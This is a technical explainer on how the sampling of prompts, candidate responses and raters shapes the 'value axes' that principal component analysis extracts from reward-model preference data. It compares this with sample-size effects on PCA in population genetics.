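# How the choice of prompts and raters shapes the value axes a reward model learns

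## Preference data, reward models and principal components

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number that estimates how good people would find the response. To train it, developers show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and fit the model to those choices. They then adjust the AI system so that its responses score higher. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

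Because the reward model substitutes for human judgement during training, researchers want to know what it has learned. Some extract "value axes" from preference data, which are the main directions along which responses, or the people judging them, differ. One axis might run from cautious to blunt, another from secular to traditional. The usual method for finding these axes, principal component analysis, is sensitive to the choice of people, prompts and responses, so an axis can reflect those choices as well as what people value. Population geneticists encountered this problem earlier, using the same mathematics and much more data.

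### From a choice to a score

Preference data consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two or more candidate responses, and a choice by a rater (called an "annotator" in many papers). *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response says yes, because it is meat in a split roll. The other opens with emojis and says it depends on what each person believes. A rater who picks the second might like its open-mindedness or its emojis, or might think that a hot dog isn't a sandwich. The data usually records only the choice, without the rater's reason.

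A rater's choice is also relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

To get from wins and losses to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that its chance of winning equals its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a reward *r*, the formula becomes

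P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a single prompt also fits the data equally well. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether a good answer about tax law should outscore a good answer about grief, or whether either answer is good in an absolute sense.

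To fit a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its usual output with a small final layer that produces one number, the reward. For each comparison, they score both responses and compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and because the formula depends only on the difference in rewards, it amounts to logistic regression on those differences.

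Suppose a hundred raters judge the same two responses and 73 pick the first. The best-fitting lead is almost exactly 1. It would be the same if one person judged the pair a hundred times and picked the first response 73 times. Bradley–Terry treats every choice of the weaker response as noise around one set of strengths, so a lasting disagreement between two groups of people can produce the same fit as simple inconsistency.

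Other reward models, called "generative", first write a critique of a response and then derive a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a large open dataset of human comparisons, trained both generative and conventional Bradley–Terry models. Lambert still calls the Bradley–Terry version canonical.

### Three sampling decisions

Movva and colleagues describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probability distributions:

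Pr(prompt) × Pr(candidate responses | prompt) × Pr(choice | candidate responses, prompt),

where the vertical bar reads "given". A prompt comes first, often from a rater. One or more language models then generate candidate responses to it. Finally somebody chooses. Whoever designs the dataset makes a sampling decision at each step, including when they make it by default.

The prompts in a preference dataset depend partly on the instructions raters receive. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, encouraged raters to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, type whatever they like.

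Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing the candidate responses. PRISM drew responses independently from 21 language models at high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gave raters the same instructions as PRISM, but had a single model write four candidates with diverse values for its own dataset, Community Alignment. This is a form of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely. As a result, raters in the two datasets chose between quite different responses.

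Commercial teams also engineer preference pairs. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train general-purpose reasoning models, developers assembled 82,000 pairs, some of which matched a bad response from a stronger model with a good response from a weaker one. One way they got bad responses from the stronger model was to give it a slightly off-topic prompt. They explain that the reward model would otherwise have found the pairs too easy to tell apart. This is sensible for accuracy, but it means the developers partly created the differences within those pairs, and an analysis of how the responses differ would pick up those differences.

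The third decision covers who compares the responses, how often, and which comparisons are kept. Lambert writes that professional workforces supply the comparisons for the most popular language models, and lists as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values. The *Nemotron-Cascade* developers discarded all comparisons that raters had scored as ties from one of their source datasets, which reduced it from about 40,000 comparisons to 36,000. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap helps analysts distinguish differences between raters from differences in what they read, which is hard when every rater sees different prompts.

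*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the choice of prompts and raters determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and describes preference optimisation as above all "a statistical design problem".

### Principal components by hand

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows of a table differ most. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) does this by subtracting the mean of each kind of measurement and then computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

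In a hypothetical example, four raters each judge ten pairs in which one response is longer and ten other pairs in which one response uses bullet points. The table shows how often each rater picked the longer response and how often they picked the bulleted one.

| Rater | Picked the longer response | Picked the bulleted response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

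Both columns have a mean of 5. Subtracting it leaves A at (3, 2), B at (2, 3), C at (−2, −3) and D at (−3, −2).

The variance of a column is the average of its squared deviations, here (9 + 4 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 6.5 for the first column and the same for the second. The covariance of the two columns is the average of the products, (6 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 6. It is positive because raters who favour length also tend to favour bullets. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal:

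| | Length | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.5 | 6 |
| Bullets | 6 | 6.5 |

(Many textbooks divide by one less than the number of rows. That rescales the whole matrix and leaves the directions alone.)

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (12.5, 12.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 12.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so (1, −1) is a second eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.5. The two eigenvectors are at right angles.

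The direction along which data vary most is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix, meaning a direction that the matrix does not turn. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the standard derivation. The variance of the data along a direction *a* of length 1 is *a*′S*a*, where S is the covariance matrix and *a*′ is *a* written as a row. Maximising this variance while holding the length at 1 gives S*a* = λ*a*, the equation that defines an eigenvector, and the variance along that eigenvector equals its eigenvalue λ. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

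In the example the total variance is 6.5 + 6.5 = 13, and the first component accounts for 12.5 of it, or 96%. A and B sit at one end of this axis, C and D at the other. An analyst would probably call it something like "taste for thoroughness". The analyst chooses both the name and which end to call positive, since (−1, −1) solves the equation just as well. Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and they interpret it as overall size because all nine measurements enter it with the same sign.

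Adding two raters to the table reverses the order of the principal components. E picked the longer response nine times and the bulleted one once, and F did the reverse. The column means stay at 5 and the choices of A, B, C and D are unchanged, but the variances rise to 9.67 and the covariance falls to −1.33. The eigenvectors are the same two directions as before, now with eigenvalues of 8.33 for (1, 1) and 11 for (1, −1). The leading axis therefore contrasts a preference for length with a preference for bullets, and "thoroughness" comes second.

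PCA ranks directions by their variance across the rows of the table, so a component describes a population only to the extent that the rows do. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that principal components come from the dataset at hand, not from any prior definition.

The columns matter as much. Suppose the designer had shown each rater a hundred bullet-point pairs instead of ten, and the raters had chosen at the same rates. The second column would read 70, 80, 20 and 30, its variance would be a hundred times larger, and the first component would point almost entirely along the bullet-point column. Analysts can correct this distortion by first dividing each column by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance). Standardising would not undo the effect of adding E and F, and it cannot make up for a missing column. If the designer had never paired a bulleted response with a plain one, no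 component could point towards bullets, however strongly the raters felt about them.

In many reward models, the language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the final layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, note that the Bradley–Terry formula then depends only on the weights applied to the difference between the two responses' lists. The reward model is in effect one direction in the space of those differences, and PCA on the same differences gives other directions to compare with it. They also derive an approximate link between the two methods, in which the fitted direction lines up with an eigenvector. The link looks weaker than the algebra suggests, because the derivation first centres the differences. This removes the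 average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is most of what a linear reward model has to learn. Luo and colleagues say that the two methods are not equivalent. Fitting a reward model finds the direction that best predicts choices, whereas PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, whether or not that variance has much to do with what raters want.

Geneticists have long experience with PCA. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, trace its use in the field back almost thirty years, to work by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, and already describe it as a standard tool. Their table has a row for each person and a column for each genetic marker, a place in the genome where people carry one of two variants. Each entry counts a person's copies of one variant: 0, 1 or 2. The remaining steps are the ones above, apart from a rescaling of the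 columns, and the leading eigenvectors tend to separate groups of people with different ancestry. Raters correspond to the people and comparisons, loosely, to the markers. Genetics is if anything the easier case, since a person carries the same variants whichever markers a laboratory reads, while a rater's choice depends on which responses are shown. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed mathematically why uneven samples distort the results, and some recent work, such as *The peruvian genome project*, gives people from larger groups less weight to compensate. However, *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* contends that even equal samples do not make the method reliable outside simple simulations.

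## Two meanings of "value axis"

An analyst can run PCA on two different tables of preference data. If each row is a pair of responses, the components are directions along which responses differ, which this report calls response axes. If each row is a rater, as in the example with raters A to F, the components are directions along which people differ in their choices, which it calls rater axes. Papers describe both as capturing the diversity of human preferences, but an analyst cannot infer one kind of axis from the other. A dataset can contain very varied responses that raters all agree about, or similar responses that they disagree about.

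### Response axes

Luo and colleagues propose Decomposed Reward Models, a method that produces response axes. They use a language model with fixed parameters to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of 2,048 numbers for the smaller of their two main models and 4,096 for the larger. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's to get *z*, a list of the same length. They do this for about 550,000 pairs, some judged by people and some by GPT models, and run PCA on all the *z*'s.

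Each component has one number per embedding coordinate, so it can serve as the final layer of a reward model, which Luo and colleagues call a reward head. Because a component's sign is arbitrary, they keep both the component and its negative, so 50 components give 100 heads.

Adapting the heads to a new user, or to a quality such as humour, takes a few pairs with known choices. Each head's average penalty on these pairs is computed using the same logistic penalty as in ordinary reward training. Each head then gets a weight proportional to *e* raised to minus its average penalty, so a head with a penalty of 0.3 gets about 1.8 times the weight of one with a penalty of 0.9. The weighted sum of the heads is the personalised reward model, which needs no further training.

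The main test covered user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour, five categories from RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), a test set for preferences that depend on context. The method used five example pairs per category. A second test used RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, with 15 examples per category. Luo and colleagues compared the PCA heads with a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs, and with 100 random heads weighted using the same few examples. The table gives the share of pairs on which each version scored the right response higher.

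| Heads | RPR, Gemma-2B | RPR, Llama3-8B | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Random heads (uniform) | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| Random heads (Gaussian) | 0.771 | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.868 |
| PCA heads | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.885 |

The PCA heads score highest in every column, but the single head is a weak baseline because it used no examples of the quality being tested. The random heads did use such examples. With Gemma-2B on RPR, the PCA heads improve on the single head by 0.186, and the better set of random heads improves on it by 0.134. The difference of 0.052 is a fairer measure of what PCA adds.

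Luo and colleagues also tried an instruction-following model, Gemma-2-9B, in place of a reward model. The PCA heads scored 0.796 on RPR, against 0.746 for the single head and 0.630 for random heads. That is a gain of about 7% over the single head and 26% over random heads, though the paper's text mistakenly gives 26% as the gain over the single head.

Luo and colleagues also scored each head separately. With Gemma-2B, the best head for humour scored 0.964, against 0.690 for the single trained head, and they take results like this as evidence that individual heads are interpretable. But they picked the best of 100 heads on the same items that produced the score, and each category has only 80-odd items. If 100 independent heads guessed at random on 84 items, the best would score about 0.64, so luck cannot explain 0.964, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. If 100 independent heads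 all had a true accuracy of 0.80, the best would score about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.885 reported for the best head on linguistic creativity. Random heads, weighted from five examples, reached 0.907 on humour, so funny and unfunny responses seem easy to separate in this embedding, with or without principal components.

### What the raters' choices contribute

Luo and colleagues write that their components capture "distinct aspects of preference", but their definitions support a weaker claim. The argument below is not in their paper, but it follows from how they define *z*.

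Suppose two responses have embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then *z* is (2, −1) if the rater picks the first and (−2, 1) if the rater picks the second. PCA works with the products of the entries of *z*, which form the matrix *zz*′. In both cases, this matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns *z* into −*z*, and the two minus signs cancel in every product.

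The choices therefore affect the covariance only through the mean of *z*, which PCA subtracts before it does anything else. (Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write out this subtraction when they describe the method, and the software library that Luo and colleagues used does it by default.) With μ for the mean, the covariance matrix is

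E[*zz*′] − μμ′.

The first term depends only on the responses. The second also depends on the raters' choices, but reversing every choice turns μ into −μ and leaves μμ′ unchanged. For a fixed embedding, then, raters who consistently preferred the worse response would produce the same axes as raters who consistently preferred the better one.

Subtracting the mean also shrinks any preference that raters share. Suppose every pair contains one formal and one casual response, and this difference adds +1 to *z* when the rater picks the formal one and −1 otherwise. If raters pick the formal response in a share *p* of pairs, the variance along formality is 4*p*(1 − *p*). It equals 1 when the choices split evenly, 0.36 when 90% go the same way, and 0 when all of them do. In the last case PCA would find no formality axis, even if raters chose the formal response every time.

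*From Weights to Words* (2026), a paper on describing models of people's choices in plain language, uses a covariance that doesn't depend on which options people chose. It is the covariance of the difference between two options paired under "a chosen pairing distribution", and the paper notes that its eigenvalues are twice those of the options' own embeddings. This is expected, since the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. The variance of the differences is larger still if a designer generates candidates to be unlike each other. In this sense, a response axis describes the candidates and how someone paired them.

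Choices can also enter through the embedding. The Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B models in the table are themselves reward models, and their earlier training on preference data shaped the embeddings that PCA analyses. The first component alone scores 0.735 on RewardBench with Gemma-2B and 0.869 with Llama3-8B, slightly better than the single trained head in both cases. Luo and colleagues count this result in favour of their theory, and Sun and van der Schaar go further and say that the first head "aligns with the majority preference". The earlier training may explain the result, because training a reward model pushes chosen and rejected responses apart in the embedding, and the reward could well become the direction of greatest variance there. Luo and colleagues rank individual heads only for these two reward models, so their results don't show how the first component of an ordinary language model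 would do.

There is some reason to expect it to do worse. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) models the part of an embedding that carries a person's stance on a topic as a small subspace, with the rest carrying wording and other things. It tests embeddings on sets of three texts: a statement, a second statement with the same stance in different words, and a third with the opposite stance in similar words. The usual similarity measure can place the third text closer to the first than the second is. PCA on such an embedding would rank wording highly whenever the candidates' wording varied a lot, whatever the raters thought of it.

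### The argument from PCA to reward training

Luo and colleagues' derivation of a link between PCA and reward training has a problem besides the centring of the differences, namely a sign. Their reward model maximises the average of log σ(*w*′*z*) minus a penalty λ‖*w*‖², where σ is the logistic function, *w* is the reward head and λ is a positive number. At the best *w*, the slope is zero:

E[(1 − σ(*w*′*z*)) *z*] = 2λ*w*.

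For small values of *x*, they replace 1 − σ(*x*) with ½ + *cx*, where *c* is a constant. The centred differences average zero, so the ½ drops out, leaving *c*Σ*w* = 2λ*w*, or Σ*w* = (2λ/*c*)*w*. They base the link on this equation, which has the form of an eigenvector equation.

But 1 − σ(*x*) falls as *x* rises, so *c* is negative. The correct expansion is ½ − *x*/4. The equation then requires an eigenvalue of −8λ, but a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because no direction can have negative variance, so the only solution is *w* = 0. Once the average difference is gone, the data no longer favour any direction overall, and a linear reward model does best by giving every response the same score. The conclusion still fails if *w* must have length 1, as the paper requires earlier in the argument, because under the same approximation the best direction of length 1 is the one with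 the *least* variance.

If we keep the mean instead, the solution for small weights is

*w* ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹ E[*z*],

where Σ is now E[*zz*′] and I is the identity matrix. The responses determine Σ, and the choices determine which way E[*z*] points. A principal component and a trained reward head coincide only if E[*z*] happens to lie along that component, which is plausible for the embedding of a trained reward model and has no particular reason to hold elsewhere.

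To see how much they can differ, suppose that the two responses in a pair always differ by 2 units in length and 1 unit in accuracy, and that the longer response is the more accurate one in half of the pairs. Raters pick the longer response 55% of the time and the more accurate one 70% of the time. Then Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and E[*z*] is (0.2, 0.4). With λ close to zero, the formula gives *w* ≈ (0.1, 0.8), so the reward model weights a unit of accuracy about eight times as heavily as a unit of length. (Fitting the model without the approximation gives about (0.12, 0.86).) PCA on the same data puts length first, with about 83% of the variance, because the responses differ more in length.

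The test scores in the table do not depend on the derivation. High-variance directions are sensible components, since a direction along which responses barely differ cannot separate many pairs. The few examples then supply the preference. Each component comes with its negative, and the average *z* of those examples determines which of the two gets the larger weight. With RPR, five new choices per category determine whether the model rewards or penalises a direction, while the 550,000 pairs mostly determine which directions are available. Movva and colleagues also look for features in the differences between responses, but they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding using a few features from a large set.

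### Rater axes from weight vectors

To find rater axes, an analyst needs to know which choices came from the same person. An anonymous identifier is enough. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use such identifiers to fit a model in which everyone shares a set of reward features, such as concision or warmth, and each rater *h* has a personal weight for each feature:

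*r*ₕ(prompt, response) = *w*ₕ₁φ₁ + *w*ₕ₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₕ_dφ_d.

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the response's scores on the shared features. A rater with weights (2, −1) on concision and warmth likes concise responses and dislikes warm ones. Barreto and colleagues learn the features and weights together from the raters' choices. For a new person, they keep the features and fit only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples. The model is low-rank because it has far fewer features than raters.

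*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same architecture at about the same time, but it requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Two raters can therefore differ in how much they care about a feature but cannot take opposite sides on it. With a single feature, all raters get the same reward model. LoRe needs two features, one the negative of the other, to represent one person who likes jokes and another who hates them.

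*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) comes closest to PCA. Its method starts with a table of the raters' choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation that underlies PCA, splits this table into positions for the raters and scores for the pairs, which serve as starting values for training. Swapping the order of the two responses in a pair flips the sign of a whole column but doesn't change the distances between raters. Changing a rater's choices, however, moves that rater. This differs from response axes, where raters could reverse all their choices without changing any positions.

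Barreto and colleagues tested their model on artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. This allows for 8,192 different raters. After ten examples from each of 500 new raters, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Adapting only the final layer of a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices did no better than a model with no adaptation. Barreto and colleagues suggest that features learned without telling raters apart cannot capture how raters vary. That may be too strong, given that Luo and colleagues could pick out humour in the embedding of a pooled reward model with five examples. Adapting the final layer may have failed partly because ten examples are very few for adjusting about two thousand weights.

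The evidence from real raters is less encouraging. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a Bradley–Terry model without personal weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a bug in LoRe's released preprocessing code affected those accuracies, citing correspondence with its developers. On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe mostly memorised its training data, fitting 99.5% of the choices it trained on but only 61% of those held back for testing. The reward model that supplied its embeddings scored 64% without this extra training.

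Eldagla and colleagues then fitted their own model, which splits each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and lets both be negative. They used 200 raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part raised accuracy by about three percentage points, to 67%. Setting the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the noise. Restricting the analysis to raters with at least 200 pairs made no difference, and personal deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

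A null result like this could mean that the method is too weak to find differences between raters. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by introducing known differences. For 60 artificial raters designed to disagree, a rater's own direction predicted their held-back choices about 40 points better than another rater's direction did. In the real datasets, the gap was roughly zero. The researchers also added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can recover strong individual preferences from this amount of data if the embedding contains them. But both checks put the preferences into the embedding, which came from a reward model with a single score for everyone. That embedding could have lost distinctions that matter only to some raters. Eldagla and colleagues allow that weaker or differently encoded preferences may remain. These raters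 may also have had little to disagree about in the candidate responses.

Even when personal weights predict choices, the individual features may not mean anything. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if the weights are unconstrained, one can mix the features in any reversible way, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. For example, a model with features for "concise" and "formal" fits just as well as one with features for their sum and difference. PCA chooses among these alternatives by requiring the features to be at right angles and to capture the most variance, but those criteria are conventions.

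A rater's position on the axes is also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises the existing low-rank models for representing each person's weights as a single point with no margin of error. In the PRISM experiment by Bose and colleagues, the average rater supplied fewer than four training comparisons, which is too few to place individuals precisely.

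Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its dataset and its error in the population the raters came from. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is tightest when each comparison comes from a new rater. But one choice isn't enough to place a rater on an axis, so this design, though best for estimating the population's average error, is the worst for finding out how its members differ.

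### PCA on votes

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, applies PCA to people's opinions without a reward model or an embedding. Taiwan's government used it when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants read short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own statements for others to vote on.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. Polis builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where the entries are +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant has not seen a statement, Polis fills in the average vote on it. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, runs PCA, and keeps the first two components as a map. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains PCA geometrically. Someone who had voted on every statement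 would be a point in a space with one dimension per statement, and PCA finds the flat surface closest to all the points. Polis then sorts the participants on the map into two to five opinion groups.

Filling in averages puts a participant who skipped most statements near the middle of the map, where a true moderate would also land. Polis compensates by multiplying each participant's distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements.

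Statements are affected in a similar way, and Small and colleagues do not discuss a correction for this. After centring, every filled-in vote is zero, so a statement's variance in the table equals its variance among actual voters multiplied by the share of participants who voted on it. If two statements have the same variance among their voters, but 80% of participants voted on one and 20% on the other, the first contributes four times as much variance to the table. An axis can therefore be pulled towards a statement just because more participants voted on it.

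Polis shows some statements more often than others. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and worked out from the source code how the software chooses the next statement to show. It gives higher priority to new statements, statements that many people agree with, and statements far from the centre of the current map. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement gets 121 times the priority of one equally far from the centre with unanimous disagreement, and after thirty votes it gets 961 times the priority. Because of a bug, the software gave all statements the same priority between March 2025 and July 2026. Prioritising statements far from the centre also creates a loop in which statements that already separate participants get more votes and so weigh more heavily in the next round of PCA.

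Organisers also influence which statements participants vote on. They wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and in 59 of the 115 conversations where Gelauff could establish the policy, participants' statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. Gelauff recomputed the opinion groups from the final votes, rather than updating them from one round to the next as Polis does, and got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, and advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

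### Matching genetics to preference data

A Polis table looks much like a geneticist's table. The signs are arbitrary in both, because a laboratory can count copies of either variant at a marker and an analyst can list either response first. The table below shows how both kinds of value axis correspond to the genetic case.

| Genetics | Rater axes | Response axes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Rater | Response pair |
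| Marker | Comparison | Coordinate of the embedding |
| Allele (the variant a person carries) | Choice | Difference between the two responses |
| Population | Group of raters | Source of prompts |
| Discovery panel | Models that wrote the candidates | No close match |

Geneticists first look for markers in a group of people called a discovery panel. If everyone in the panel carries the same variant at some place in the genome, that place does not become a marker, even if people elsewhere differ there. The language models that write candidate responses limit rater axes in a similar way. If none of them produces a blunt refusal, no comparison includes one, and raters who would have disagreed about blunt refusals look alike. In Polis, the organisers and early participants limit the axes this way.

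The analogy changes for response axes, where the "individuals" are pairs of responses and the populations a designer can over- or under-sample are sources of prompts. Luo and colleagues combined several sources, including HH-RLHF, which contains human choices, and UltraFeedback, which contains choices made by a GPT model. Adding 100,000 coding prompts to such a mixture would be like adding 100,000 people from one country to a genetic study. Adding raters from a new country would barely move the response axes if they judged the same pairs, because their choices could affect the covariance only through the mean. A developer could therefore recruit a representative set of raters and still get response axes that reflect whichever prompts were easiest to collect.

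Rater axes fit the analogy better, though not perfectly. A rater may choose differently on seeing the same comparison again, whereas a laboratory that reads the same marker twice nearly always gets the same answer. In many preference datasets, each rater sees a tiny fraction of the comparisons, while geneticists can usually read most markers in most people. Raters also don't inherit their choices as people inherit variants from shared ancestors. That inheritance gives geneticists a theory of why two people's rows resemble each other and sometimes lets them interpret a component as a trace of history. The genetic results that carry over most directly are those that follow from the algebra of the table, above all the effect of how many rows come from each group.

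## How sample sizes move principal components in genetic data

### From shared ancestors to positions on an axis

At any one place in the genome, the copies that two people carry descend from a single copy in some past ancestor. Geneticists call the time back to that ancestor the coalescence time. It varies along the genome, because people inherit different stretches from different ancestors, but its average measures how closely two people are related. McVean showed that these averages determine where PCA can be expected to place each person. (Two quite different histories can therefore produce the same plot, if they lead to the same averages.)

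His argument assumes that each marker goes back to a single mutation. Two genomes then both carry the mutation only if it arose in an ancestor they share. Let *t*ᵢⱼ be the average coalescence time of genomes *i* and *j*, *R* the time back to the common ancestor of the whole sample, and *T* the total length of all the branches in the sample's family tree. The chance that both genomes carry the mutation at a random marker is

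(*R* − *t*ᵢⱼ) / *T*.

PCA subtracts each marker's average before comparing people. *R* then cancels out, and the expected similarity of the two genomes becomes

(*t*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ − *m* − *t*ᵢⱼ) / *T*,

where *t*ᵢ is genome *i*'s average coalescence time with everyone in the sample, and *m* is the average over all pairs. The eigenvectors of the table of these similarities give people's positions on the components, up to a scale factor.

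The time *t*ᵢⱼ depends only on the two genomes. The other times are averages over the sample, so they change when a geneticist samples more people from one group, even though nobody's ancestry has changed.

Suppose populations A and B have split, and time is scaled so that the average coalescence time is 1 for two genomes from the same population and 1.02 for two from different populations. If the sample has equal numbers from each, the numerator of the formula is 0.01 for any two genomes from the same population. If 80% of the sample comes from A, the numerator is 0.0016 for two genomes from A and 0.0256 for two from B. The pair from B now looks 16 times as similar as the pair from A, although both pairs have the same average coalescence time, because the sample average has moved towards A and B's genomes now all lie far from it in the same direction.

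### Two groups of unequal size

We can find the groups' positions on the axis that separates them without any genetics. Let *d* be the distance between the groups, and put B at 0 and A at *d*. If a fraction *f* of the sample comes from A, the sample mean is *fd*. Subtracting this mean puts A at (1 − *f*)*d* and B at −*fd*. McVean derives the same positions from coalescence times and also shows that *d*² is proportional to the extra coalescence time between the populations, which is 0.02 in the example above.

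The variance along the axis is the average squared position:

*f*(1 − *f*)²*d*² + (1 − *f*)*f*²*d*² = *f*(1 − *f*)*d*².

| Share of sample from A | Position of A | Position of B | Variance along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5*d* | −0.5*d* | 0.25*d*² |
| 80% | 0.2*d* | −0.8*d* | 0.16*d*² |
| 95% | 0.05*d* | −0.95*d* | 0.0475*d*² |

The origin is the average of the people in the sample, so the larger group always lies nearer to it. In the 80/20 sample, B is four times as far from the origin as A. If the sample had more people from B than from A, B would be the nearer group, so the plot doesn't show that A is the typical population and B the unusual one.

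Unequal group sizes also reduce the variance along the axis separating A and B, and PCA ranks axes by variance. Suppose people also differ along a second, unrelated direction, such as a north–south gradient that runs through both populations, with a variance of 0.2*d*². The axis separating A and B has a variance of 0.25*d*² in the 50/50 sample, so it comes first, but only 0.16*d*² in the 80/20 sample, so it comes second. An analyst who kept only the first component of the 80/20 sample would miss the two populations, even though they are as far apart as before.

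With more than two groups, each group's position depends on the other groups' shares of the sample. François and Gain (2021), in *A spectral theory for Wright’s inbreeding coefficients and related quantities*, give the general rule. At each marker, a group's average deviation is the sum of its differences from the other groups, each weighted by the other group's share. A group's position therefore depends mostly on how it differs from the largest groups.

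Bryc, Bryc and Silverstein (2013), in *Separation of the largest eigenvalues in eigenanalysis of genotype data*, show how sample sizes affect the ranking of principal components. They simulated three groups that were equally different from each other and made up a half, a third and a sixth of the sample. They did not subtract the averages, so their largest eigenvalue mostly reflects what all the groups have in common. The next two, which reflect differences between groups, were 0.036 and 0.018. With equal shares, their formula gives 0.030 for both. The unequal group sizes alone made one eigenvalue twice as large as the other.

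Geneticists often measure how much groups differ with F_ST, the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups. McVean shows that with two groups, the first component's share of the total variance equals F_ST. With the coalescence times used above, that share is 0.99% in the 50/50 sample and 0.64% in the 80/20 sample. F_ST is therefore a poor check on PCA if the analyst calculates it using the sample's own proportions. François and Gain warn that uneven sampling biases F_ST and PCA in similar ways.

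The percentages of variance reported for real data need the same caution. *Genomic analysis of breed composition and population structure in Montana composite cattle* (Almeida, Espigolan and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,947 animals, of which 14,998 belonged to a single breed, Nellore. The first component explained 69.5% of the variance with all the animals, 30.8% without the Nellore cattle, and 50.8% without the two largest groups. Leaving out a breed also changes which breeds are compared, so sample size cannot explain all of the difference. Still, someone who saw only the 69.5% figure would have a very different idea of how dominant that axis is than someone who saw all three.

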